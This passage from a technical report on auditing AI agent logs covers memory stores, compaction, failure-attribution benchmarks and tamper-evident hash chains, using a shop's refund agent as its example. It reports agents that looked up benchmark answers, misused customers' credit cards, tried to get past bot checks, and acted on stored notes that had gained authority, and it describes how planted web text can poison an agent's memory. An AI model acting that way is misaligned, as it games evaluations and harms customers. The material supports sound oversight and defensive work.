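The notes a search returns are easy to confuse with the notes that reach the model's input. A search may return ten notes when the harness has room for three. If a correct note about payment R-118 had ranked fourth, the agent would have stored and found it, but the model would never have received it. The developer would then need to change the ranking or the limit, not the way the agent writes notes.

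### Why today's store can't show last month's input

Suppose the customer's bank asks in April why the shop paid twice. The memory store now holds only the wording from e7, "paid 9 March". An investigator who reran the original search would get this accurate-looking note and might conclude that the model had ignored it.

Restoring an old copy of the store helps, but it may not reproduce the search. The shop may have since installed new search software, which could rank the same notes differently. The harness may also have changed how many results it passes on. The retrieval record from 9 March is the only direct evidence of what the search returned that day.

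Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes hosted memory stores in which every change to a note adds a version to the note's history. Nobody can edit that version afterwards, except to remove sensitive content. Each version records whether someone created, modified or deleted the note, and when. It also records who made the change, which can be an agent's session, a person, an automated service or the holder of an access key. If an agent made the change, the version includes the session but not the person who started it, so an auditor has to look that up separately. The agent's reads appear as ordinary tool calls in the session's event log, not in the version history.

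Versions of a note remain after an agent deletes it, so an investigator can still read what it said. As of June 2026, Anthropic guaranteed to keep versions for only 30 days, though it kept recent ones longer, and it advised customers who needed more to export the history themselves. A shop that receives complaints months after a payment should export its history.

### Keeping the original and the summary

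Compaction changes the model's input during a run. Suppose a manager begins a long run with the instruction "Don't refund order 4502 until the parcel is back". Two hundred steps later, the harness replaces the early messages with a summary that leaves out that instruction, and the agent pays the refund.

If the log keeps both the original messages and the summary, along with the time of the compaction, an investigator can see that the manager gave the instruction and that the model no longer had it when it made the payment. With only the original messages, the agent appears to have disobeyed, and with only the summary, nobody appears to have given the instruction. The remedy is to protect instructions from compaction, since a stricter prompt would probably have been compacted too.

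*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and attaching them to the summary preserved most of them. The paper also cites a study of programming tasks in which agents solved as many tasks with placeholders for old tool results as with summaries, at lower cost. It concludes that rewriting causes more of the loss than shortening does. That is plausible, but the programming study did not measure how many constraints survived.

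The paper recommends logging which constraints and identifiers each compaction kept or dropped, with a link to the full transcript. Ordinary code can check whether an order number survived compaction. Checking whether a paraphrased instruction kept its meaning takes another model, which can also make mistakes. These checks also require a readable summary, which deployers may not have. In Codex, for example, part of the compacted history is encrypted.

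Errors in a summary can also persist after the run ends. If the harness extracts notes from the summary instead of the original messages, it stores those errors as facts.

### Tracing the second refund

The investigation of run 58 can start at the payment and work backwards. Each record suggests a different repair:

| Record | What it shows | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service's list | R-118 on 3 March and R-207 on 9 March, both for order 4471 | Block a second refund on an order unless a person approves it |
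| Tool call c-7 | The agent paid without a lookup | Require a lookup before every payment |
| Retrieval in e2 | The model received a week-old note about a debt | Show the note's age and tell the model to check old debts |
| Version history of m-31 | No change between 2 March and 9 March | Find out why the payment on 3 March didn't lead to an update |
| Log of run 41 | The run paid R-118 and broke off before it updated the note | Have the harness record each payment in memory itself |

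The log of run 41 shows that the error arose from a failure after the agent paid but before it updated the note. If the harness wrote "payment started" to the note before sending the request, then after a crash the note would show that warning instead of making the debt look unpaid. On restart, the harness could check with the payment service whether the payment had gone through.

Fixing the source of the error isn't enough, because other things can make a note wrong. For example, an employee might pay a refund by hand without updating the agent's memory. Blocking repeated refunds at the payment service protects the shop in that case too.

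The responder also has to correct m-31 by writing a new version that lists both payments, because no existing version has been right since 3 March. Undoing the last change would restore "Shop still owes $80", and the next run could pay a third time. The responder should then search the logs for other runs that made a payment and ended without a memory write, as these may also have left notes out of date.

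### Notes that gain authority

A note that omits the source of a claim can mislead an agent about what it may do, even if the claim is true. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the source of a claim when they turn a conversation into notes. In one example, a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, and the model stores "The user lives in Seattle", as it would if the user had said so. The agent later updates the user's profile without permission.

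The researchers built the benchmark's 350 pairs of conversations from 50 customer-service dialogues. In each pair, the user states a claim in one conversation, and in the other the same claim comes from a source that doesn't permit the later action, such as a tool result or a suggestion from the agent itself. The researchers combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing notes. They adapted five of the sets from memory products such as Mem0 and Letta, so the results don't show how the products themselves perform.

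On average, the models left the unauthorised claim out of their notes in 74.0% of cases, stored it with its limits intact in 8.2%, and stored it as if it had more authority in 17.8%. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits (17.8 ÷ 26.0). Claims lost their limits in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorised claims.

Zhan and colleagues measured storing and acting separately. GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to only 5.2% of the claims, but it had stored only 11.2% of them. If the researchers had measured only the final action, its failure to store most claims would have looked like caution.

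In the second part of the benchmark, models received a finished note and a task. The correct action depended on where the claim had originally come from:

| What the model received | Took the action when prohibited | Took the action when permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Note that mentions its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
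| Note that mentions its source, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models acted about equally often in both cases because they had no way to tell them apart. Mentioning the source in the note's text helped only a little. A separate label worked much better, so the source should have its own field in the record.

A complete system, in which one model assigned the labels automatically, reduced prohibited actions from 59 in 350 cases to none. Permitted actions stayed about the same, at 140 instead of 139. Zero in 350 is still compatible with a true rate of prohibited actions of up to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues also chose the models for this test because they had done well in earlier ones. The labels couldn't restore information the agent had failed to store. Even when the user had stated the claim directly, the agent stored it in only 256 of 350 cases.

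The right labels depend on the deployer. In this benchmark, a direct statement from the user authorises the action and a tool result doesn't. The shop would need nearly the reverse for refunds. A customer's claim that the shop owes $80 shouldn't authorise a payment, but a result from the payment service is good evidence of what the shop has paid.

### Stale and poisoned entries

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Agents that marked contradicted entries as revoked stayed accurate. The refund agent fits this pattern, because without m-31 it might have looked up the order. If a log records when an entry became invalid and which entry replaced it, a developer can find the runs that used the old entry after that point.

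Memory poisoning means that an outsider gets false information or instructions into an agent's memory. The outsider can do this without access to the store, because an agent may read a manipulated web page, save part of it as a useful note and retrieve the note weeks later. The paper cites an experiment in which a web agent stored planted instructions after viewing a single product page and then recalled them on other websites. Anthropic warns of the same risk in its hosted stores, because later sessions treat the stored text as trusted memory.

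An attacker's text can be saved to an agent's memory in one run and cause harm in a later one. A responder who reads only the later run finds an instruction from the agent's own memory and no trace of an attacker. If the record of the memory write identifies the web page or message that the text came from, the responder can trace the instruction to its source. The responder can then search for every note from that source, every run that retrieved one of those notes, and every action that followed.

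The harness has to fill in the source field, because text can misstate its own source. A hostile page might include the words "confirmed by the manager", and a model could copy them into the note. The harness has a record of which tool call delivered the text. But a correct source field shows only where the information came from, and even a well-meaning employee can write a note that is wrong.

The researchers tested how much such links help by simulating 120 agent runs with planted faults, including notes that gained authority and approvals that the agent reused after a rollback. A program then tried to trace each fault to the step that caused it. It found the right step in 98.3% of runs with the full records, 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. Because the researchers designed the records for these kinds of fault, the results are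 better evidence that the missing fields matter than of how often an investigator would succeed with real incidents.

### Undoing changes to memory

Version control lets a deployer return memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a copy of the agent's entire memory after every write and also keeps a running list of the writes. Google's hosted memory service instead keeps a separate revision history for each memory. Copies of the entire memory take more space, but they show which notes existed together at a given moment, which an investigator needs to know to reconstruct a search.

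ChronoMem also accepts requests in plain language, such as "go back to when I still lived in Boston", and finds the matching version by searching short descriptions of the changes. It picked the right version in 20.5% of requests on one benchmark. On another, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's results table but 39.4% in its text. The system should therefore show a person the version it picked before restoring it.

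Rolling back the memory store works better than asking a model to ignore what it has read. Su and colleagues gave three models the full history and told them to answer as if the later part had never happened. The models scored between 13.5% and 24.7% on questions about the earlier state, compared with 31.3% to 55.1% after a rollback. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such an instruction more reliably.

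A rollback can also destroy evidence. ChronoMem deletes the later versions when it restores an earlier one, so a responder should export them first. In Anthropic's hosted stores, a user restores a note by saving its old text as a new version, so the faulty version stays in the history for as long as the service retains it. Neither method reverses what the agent did before the rollback, so someone still has to ask the customer to return the shop's second $80.

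### What each reader gains

Developers can use memory logs to distinguish four failures that look alike in the final answer: the agent never stored the fact, failed to update it, didn't find it, or found it but didn't use it. Only the retrieval record can separate the last two, so it is worth keeping, but it is the record tools most often leave out by default.

Auditors can check whether a stored rule or preference came from someone entitled to set it. Researchers can give two models the same copy of a memory store, so that differences in memory aren't mistaken for differences between the models. Incident responders benefit mainly from tracing a bad entry to the runs that read it. They still have to check whether those runs harmed customers, because a run may have retrieved the entry and ignored it.

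### Deleting a memory and keeping its history

The version history helps these readers, but keeping it can conflict with a user's wishes. Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete everything its agent remembers about them. If the shop deletes m-31, the agent can no longer retrieve the note, but the version history still contains the text. The customer may not consider the note deleted, and it may not count as deleted under data-protection law.

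Anthropic's hosted stores offer a compromise called redaction, which removes a version's text, path, size and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) but keeps the record of who made the change and when. To redact the current version of a live note, the shop must first delete the note or write a new version. Removing the hash is sensible for short notes, because anyone who suspected that the note read "Shop still owes $80 refund on order 4471" could otherwise confirm it by computing that sentence's hash and comparing the two.

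After redaction, an auditor can still tell that run 58 changed a note on 9 March, but not that the old wording was wrong. If the shop is still disputing the second payment, it may have good reason to keep the text a little longer, somewhere the agent can't search and few employees can open.

Redacting the note also leaves its copies unchanged. The old wording of m-31 is in the transcript of run 58, in the model's reasoning in e3 and possibly in a merged note or a compaction summary. To find these copies, the shop needs the same links between entries and their sources that a responder uses to trace a poisoned note. A shop that never recorded those links could search for the order number, but would miss a merged note that leaves out the number, such as "Customer is waiting for an $80 refund".

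## Finding faults and studying behaviour from logs

When a run fails, the developer wants to know which step to fix. This is often not the step where the failure becomes visible. In the invented run below, the shop has one agent that serves the customer and another that checks its work. The customer has asked for a refund on order 4516.

| Step | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service agent | Looks up order 4561 |
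| 2 | Shop's database | Order 4561: kettle, $35, another customer's name |
| 3 | Checking agent | "Order details confirmed" |
| 4 | Service agent | issue_refund: order 4561, $35 |
| 5 | Payment service | Error: order already refunded |
| 6 | Service agent | "We have already paid your refund" |

The service agent swapped two digits in step 1, and the later steps used the wrong order. The payment service worked correctly, but the only error message is in step 5, so a developer who searches the log for errors might start by repairing the payment call.

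### Defining the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t and replace it with a correct action. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps change so that they are correct too. Call this new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

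Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the example, that mistake is step 1, because the refund would have gone through with the right order number.

Because this definition assumes that all later steps go well, it can select an early mistake from which the agents had already recovered. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Zhang and colleagues' own data. The coordinating agent got around the marked failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path. Barke and colleagues therefore look for the first failure from which the run never recovers.

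*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes the agents' roles into account. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. By this rule, the decisive error in the example is step 3, where the checking agent confirmed an order in another customer's name.

The shop may well want to fix both steps. But a benchmark accepts only the answer that fits its definition, so a model can lose marks for a diagnosis that would have helped the developer.

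### The main tests

Researchers call this task failure attribution. They test models on it by comparing the models' answers with human labels of failed runs. Three datasets are in wide use: Who&When, from Zhang and colleagues; the AgentRx benchmark; and TRAIL, which Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) built from traces in a format based on OpenTelemetry.

| | Who&When | TRAIL | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
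| Size | 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems | 148 traces with 841 errors | 170 failed runs |
| Label | Responsible agent and decisive step | Place and type of every error | First unrecoverable failure and its type |
| Annotators | Three experts, who discussed uncertain cases until they agreed | Four people with experience in software and log debugging | Three people, who first marked every failure and then chose the critical one |
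| First results | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% | 11% for place and type together | Step 36–83%, depending on the kind of task |

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it in total and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

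If two people agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Barke and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 on 30 runs. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, on their own set of 220 failures. Before any discussion, their annotators' alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Because experts disagree on some labels, matching 100% of them is not a realistic target for a model.

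### What models can find

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the logs in several ways. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, but it was usually better at finding the mistaken step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. With the whole log, it found the step in only 12.5–13.5% of the runs from automatically generated systems, where random guessing would score 19%. All the methods scored close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

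Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, reading the same raw logs, found the step in 46.4% of the runs from generated systems and 22.4% of those from a hand-built one. GPT-4o had scored 13.5% and 3.5% in the same setting, where the model isn't given the correct answer to the task.

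Bakish and colleagues then had a model turn each log into a graph, with arrows showing which steps reused another step's faulty output. A second model started from a suspicious step and followed the arrows back, checking each link against the original log. This raised the scores to 55.2% and 29.3%. The gain for the hand-built system was four more runs out of 58. They also report that 84% of the answers for generated systems were within three steps of the right one, but three steps is a generous margin in logs that have at most ten.

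A simpler change helped weaker models more than stronger ones. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already identify the structure in the raw log.

AgentRx checks each step of a run against a set of rules, then gives a judge model the list of violations along with the log. A model writes the rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far, and a program or another model applies them. In one run, an agent reported 11 T-shirt options, and a check counted the options in the tool's response to verify that number.

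| Kind of run | Median number of steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Runs from two earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Many of the cloud incident runs have only three steps to choose from, which makes their high score easier to reach. Each figure in the last column is the best of several configurations, so the gains look somewhat larger than a new user should expect.

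The checks can also mislead the judge. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned around it. A safety filter blocked a request much later, at step 51, and the checks drew the judge's attention to that block instead of the missing file.

### Finding every error in a trace

TRAIL tests whether a model can find all the errors in a trace, including harmless ones, which is closer to reviewing code than to searching for one cause. Traces from its information-retrieval tasks average about 287,000 tokens, and the longest has 7.5 million. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of an error 18% of the time on the retrieval tasks and 5% of the time on coding tasks.

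Dividing the trace seems to matter more than the choice of model. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 each trace as a whole. Of the places it flagged, 29.2% matched a labelled error in retrieval tasks and 7.0% in coding tasks, though the coding figure excludes the 22.6% of traces that didn't fit the model's input. When GPT-5.4 judged each span separately and other prompts assessed the run as a whole, the figures rose to 82.3% and 86.0%.

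These scores measure the share of flagged places that are right and don't account for errors the method missed. About 29% of all spans in TRAIL contain an error, so flagging spans at random would score about 29% across the dataset. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a vendor of evaluation software, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the work.

Finding the first error in a long research task is still hard. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4, using Claude Code, correctly identified the first error in 24.3% of the easier runs and 7.3% of the harder ones.

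### Simple methods and planted errors

A 50% score for finding the turn that caused a failure is less impressive when a very simple method also reaches it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that only counts words in each turn. Each found the right turn in 82 of 163 failures. Both were right on only 36 failures, so they evidently pick up different signs of failure. Always naming the fourth turn would have been right 42 times. A benchmark score should therefore appear next to the score of a fixed guess.

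However, a fixed guess doesn't always do well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applied the comparison to 143 TRAIL traces. The best fixed position matched the labelled step in 10% of the retrieval traces and 3% of the coding traces. GPT-4o, which received each step's name, status and attributes, never matched the labelled step exactly.

Whether failures are planted or natural makes an even larger difference. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on words and fragments of words, without a language model. It found the right step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of Chen and colleagues' natural failures. Planted errors probably leave recognisable wording, and the classifier also had far more of those failures to learn from (6,257). A developer choosing a diagnostic tool should look at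 its score on natural failures, preferably from an agent similar to their own.

### Which records a diagnosis needs

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when parts of the log are missing. A model that could search the log found the right step in 30% of cases with complete traces, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. The share of cases in which it named the right agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. In the shop's example, almost any log would include the agent's name, but without the customer's message nobody could tell that 4561 was the wrong number.

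Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed one group of log fields at a time. In their artificial workflows, an agent had to update a particular record. In 216 of 312 runs, one component picked a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when the software followed the reference, updated the wrong record and failed a final check.

Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the logs. With every field available, they found the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. With only the fields that map directly to OpenTelemetry's conventions, they still detected nearly every failure, but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always picked the step that updated the wrong record instead. Traces that companies record without content, which is OpenTelemetry's default, can therefore trigger an alert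 but may not help anyone find the cause.

Removing the field that held the chosen reference reduced every model's score to zero. The design makes a large drop inevitable, because runs with different origins become identical without this field, so the result on natural failures is more convincing. On 218 of Chen and colleagues' traces, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of cases with content and in none without it.

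These experiments don't show how much each kind of agent record adds. The chosen reference is an ordinary data field, not a chain of thought, and neither team removed reasoning or self-critique on its own. Zhu and Pu removed memory operations only together with tool inputs and results. Four of the five models did at least as well without these records, perhaps because the records drew attention to later symptoms. In run 58, where the fault was in a stored note, removing the memory records would have hidden the cause.

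The same study found that models asked for a diagnosis can name a single origin even when the log doesn't support one. In some logs, two different origins were equally possible, and the models were instructed to answer that the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. A prompt to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Claude Opus 5, but had no effect on the other two models.

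### Testing a suspected cause

A diagnosis based on reading a log is only a hypothesis, because whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened in a run that never took place. The developer can test the diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and running the agent again from there. Wang and colleagues found that few of the methods in their survey do this. One that does, DoVer, edits the suspected message, instruction or plan and reruns everything after it. When Chen and colleagues let a model test its diagnoses this way, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

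One successful rerun proves little, because agents vary from run to run. In the shop's example, the developer could restart the run from step 1, 20 times with the right order number and 20 times without any correction. If 19 of the corrected runs succeed and 8 of the others do, correcting the order number clearly helps, but the agent sometimes succeeds without it. The reruns need a test copy of the payment service, or the shop will pay real refunds. Without one, the developer can compare past runs of the same task and look for actions that occur mostly in the failed ones. That is weaker evidence, since an action may be common in failed runs because the agent takes it after something has already gone wrong.

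### From single runs to patterns

Diagnoses that are too unreliable for a single run can sometimes be useful when researchers combine them across many runs. In the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three log-reading methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, even though they often picked the wrong step. Random mistakes partly cancel out across many runs, but systematic ones don't, so a method that always chose the web-browsing agent would have given the same answer.

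Researchers need categories before they can count failures. The best known set is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. According to Madvil and colleagues, it has 14 failure modes, based on 200 traces. Starting without a fixed list, experts read the traces, described what had gone wrong and merged similar descriptions. They then labelled the same traces independently, discussed disagreements and rewrote unclear definitions. The final agreement was high (κ = 0.88), but the people who labelled the traces had helped to refine the definitions, so newcomers might agree less.

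The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, such as when an agent keeps repeating a finished step; coordination between agents, such as when one agent withholds information from another; and checking the result, such as when an agent stops before verifying its work.

MAST shows researchers how a system tends to fail, but its labels don't identify the critical step in a run. It also lacks categories for some failures. When Barke and colleagues applied AgentRx to 1,022 MAST runs, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST. AgentRx has separate categories for failures such as malformed tool calls and unreachable services. A count of zero for some kind of failure may therefore mean only that the taxonomy has no category for it.

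### Shortcuts and broken tests

Transcripts can also show that a score is misleading. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led by researchers at Princeton University, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used a language model to search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. In flight-booking tasks, some had misused customers' credit cards. An answer copied from a published dataset can count as a success, and a charge to the wrong card may be scored like any other failure even though it would do much more harm in real use.

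The search also revealed that one ready-made agent for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the test itself. From the score alone, this fault in the test set-up would have looked like good performance. The project discarded the agent's results.

Agents can also leave evidence of shortcuts outside their transcripts. In October 2026, a volunteer post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that agents using models such as Grok 4.5 and GLM 5.2 had tried to get past a website's bot checks during benchmark runs, but it did not establish that any of them succeeded.

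### Searching transcripts with a language model

Nobody can read 21,730 transcripts closely, and a keyword search misses behaviour that agents describe in different words. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, lets a researcher ask a question in ordinary language, such as "Did the agent look for the answer key?" A language model reads the transcripts and returns the matching passages, and the tool can group similar ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used Docent for its search.

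Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a programming library for the same kind of work. The researcher writes a scanner, which takes a transcript and returns a result, such as yes or no with an explanation. A scanner can ask a language model a question or search for a fixed pattern. The researcher can run it on thousands of transcripts and analyse the results as a table.

The two approaches suit different stages of a study. An open question is good for discovering unexpected behaviour, while a scanner with fixed wording is better for comparing models or dates. When ordinary code can detect the behaviour, it is cheaper to run and more reliable than either. For example, a program can count refunds issued without an earlier lookup, but it can't easily detect whether an agent pressured a customer.

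Tools often shorten or filter long transcripts before the model reads them. Wang and colleagues warn that later analysis can't recover evidence removed at this stage. A filter that keeps only error messages would have dropped the swapped digits in step 1.

### Records that only look alike

Combining the logs of several agents requires a common format, which converters can provide by mapping each agent's records to the same fields. However, Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that records with the same structure may differ in meaning, since each converter relies on the conventions of its source.

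Suppose the shop buys a second agent from another company, and both logs have an entry type called "tool call". The first agent's harness writes the entry when the model proposes a call, while the second agent's writes it only after the payment service responds. If each agent proposes 100 refunds and managers reject 30 of them, the first log has 100 refund calls and the second has 70. A researcher who pools the data might conclude that the first agent is more generous with refunds, even though the two agents behave identically.

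This difference isn't visible in the format, so the researcher has to read the documentation for each harness or, better, trigger the same events in both systems and compare the entries. A blocked call, a timeout and a retry would make a good first test.

Descriptions added by a model cause a similar problem. A model may divide a run into "planning", "searching" and "checking", but another model or a reworded prompt could draw the boundaries elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that linking each label to the original text doesn't make the division stable. Researchers who report that agents spend 20% of their steps on checking should use the same labelling model and prompt throughout, and state which they used.

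### Validating a model as reader

Before researchers rely on a model's labels, they should compare a sample with labels from people. They need two measures:

precision = flagged runs that show the behaviour ÷ all flagged runs

recall = flagged runs that show the behaviour ÷ all runs that show it

Models often trade precision for recall, or the reverse. In *CodeTracer* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the steps that had contributed to failures in coding runs. GPT-5 stopped searching earlier and had higher precision (45.0% against 40.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4 searched longer and had the highest recall of the models tested (54.9%).

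Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a log reader when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a shop wants to know how often its agent promises customers a discount that the policy doesn't allow, and this happens in about 1.6% of its 20,000 runs. A reader that never flags anything would be about 98.4% accurate.

A random sample of 200 runs would contain only about three cases, too few to measure anything. The shop should instead sample the flagged and unflagged runs separately:

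| | Runs | Labelled by people | Show the behaviour | Estimate for all runs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 19,600 | 500 | 2 | 78 |

The precision is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. The estimated recall is 240 ÷ (240 + 78), or about 75%. The shop can also correct its estimate of the rate of improper promises, from the 2.0% of runs that the reader flagged to 318 ÷ 20,000, or about 1.6%.

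The recall is much less certain than the precision because it depends on just two cases found in a sample of 500 unflagged runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate among unflagged runs is 0.05% to 1.4%, which means between about 10 and 280 missed runs and a recall between 46% and 96%. If the shop labelled 2,000 unflagged runs and found 8 cases, the estimate would stay the same but the range for recall would narrow to about 61–88%. If it found no cases in 500 runs, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 120 missed runs.

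Barke and colleagues' annotators needed at least 20 minutes per run for a full diagnosis, and at that speed 700 runs would take more than 230 hours. Answering a yes-or-no question about each run is usually faster. The shop can also ask the reader to score each run from 0 to 10, then label a larger share of the unflagged runs with scores near the middle, where missed cases are likely to be concentrated. The shop then has to weight the results, because these runs would otherwise count too heavily in the estimate.

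People should label the runs without seeing the model's verdict, which might sway them. Two people should label some of the same runs, since low agreement between them usually means the question is vague. For example, "Did the agent promise an improper discount?" leaves open whether "I'll see what I can do" counts. The shop should settle the question's wording on one set of runs and measure precision and recall on another. Otherwise, it will only learn how well the wording fits the runs used to choose it.

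The results also apply only to the agent and reader the shop tested. Suppose a new version of the agent phrases its offers more cautiously and the share of flagged runs falls from 2.0% to 1.2%. The agent may be making fewer improper promises, or the reader may be missing more of them. To find out, the shop has to label a sample of the new version's runs, including some that the reader didn't flag.

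## Detecting missing and altered records

Every method so far has taken the log itself for granted. An auditor or incident responder may first have to ask whether it is sound, which involves three separate properties:

| Property | How it could fail in run 58 | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the entry was right when the harness wrote it | The critique in e6 claims a check that never took place | A record of the same event from another source |
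| Integrity: nobody has changed the entry since | Someone changes payment R-207 in e5 to R-118 | Hashes that an outsider also holds |
| Completeness: no entry is missing | The harness pays the refund but never logs call c-7 | A count or list of actions from another system |

Financial auditors make a similar distinction, testing separately whether the events in the books happened and whether the books contain every event (Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

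### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, its hash. Finding two texts with the same hash is practically impossible, so a changed text gets a different hash. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop chains three entries from run 58, and someone later changes the payment number in the second so that it looks like the earlier refund. With invented and shortened hashes, the result is:

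| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call c-7: issue_refund, order 4471, $80.00 | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | Result c-7: paid, R-207 (edited to R-118) | d90e | 42b7 |
| 3 | Reply: "Your $80 refund is on its way." | 5f33 | c816 |

A verifier who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the editor also replaces d90e with 42b7, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 5f33 depended on the old value. The last entry has no successor, so an editor can delete it, or change it along with its hash, without causing a mismatch.

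### Signatures and outside witnesses

Anyone who controls the whole log can also replace all the stored hashes with the values in the last column. The new chain is valid and contains no sign of the edit.

A digital signature on the latest hash stops an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not the shop, which has the key and can sign the new chain. To catch a change made by the shop, someone outside it has to hold a copy of the hash. If the shop's auditor received 5f33 on 9 March, a chain that ends in c816 can't be the original. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries until there is a dispute.

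The witness can also be the general public. Hash linking goes back to *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photos of its hash in the New York Times.

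Log entries can be changed or deleted without detection until the system sends out the next hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests that a high-risk system might send a hash after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator only at the end of each mission.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Witnesses should also compare their hashes with each other, because a dishonest operator could show one valid chain to the auditor and a different one to the customer's bank.

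### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain means processing every entry between it and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by hashing entries in pairs. For four entries, in simplified form:

a = H(e5), b = H(e6), c = H(e7), d = H(e8)

g = H(a || b), k = H(c || d)

root = H(g || k)

To prove that e5 is in the tree, the shop supplies e5 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the values b and k. The auditor computes a, then g, then the root, and compares this root with the one the witness holds.

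Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a 3 KB proof where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The shop could therefore prove that one refund is in the log without handing over other customers' entries.

A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in last month's tree. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use both kinds of proof in public logs of website certificates. They warn that a misbehaving log can still show different versions of itself to different readers.

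### Agent Flight Recorder

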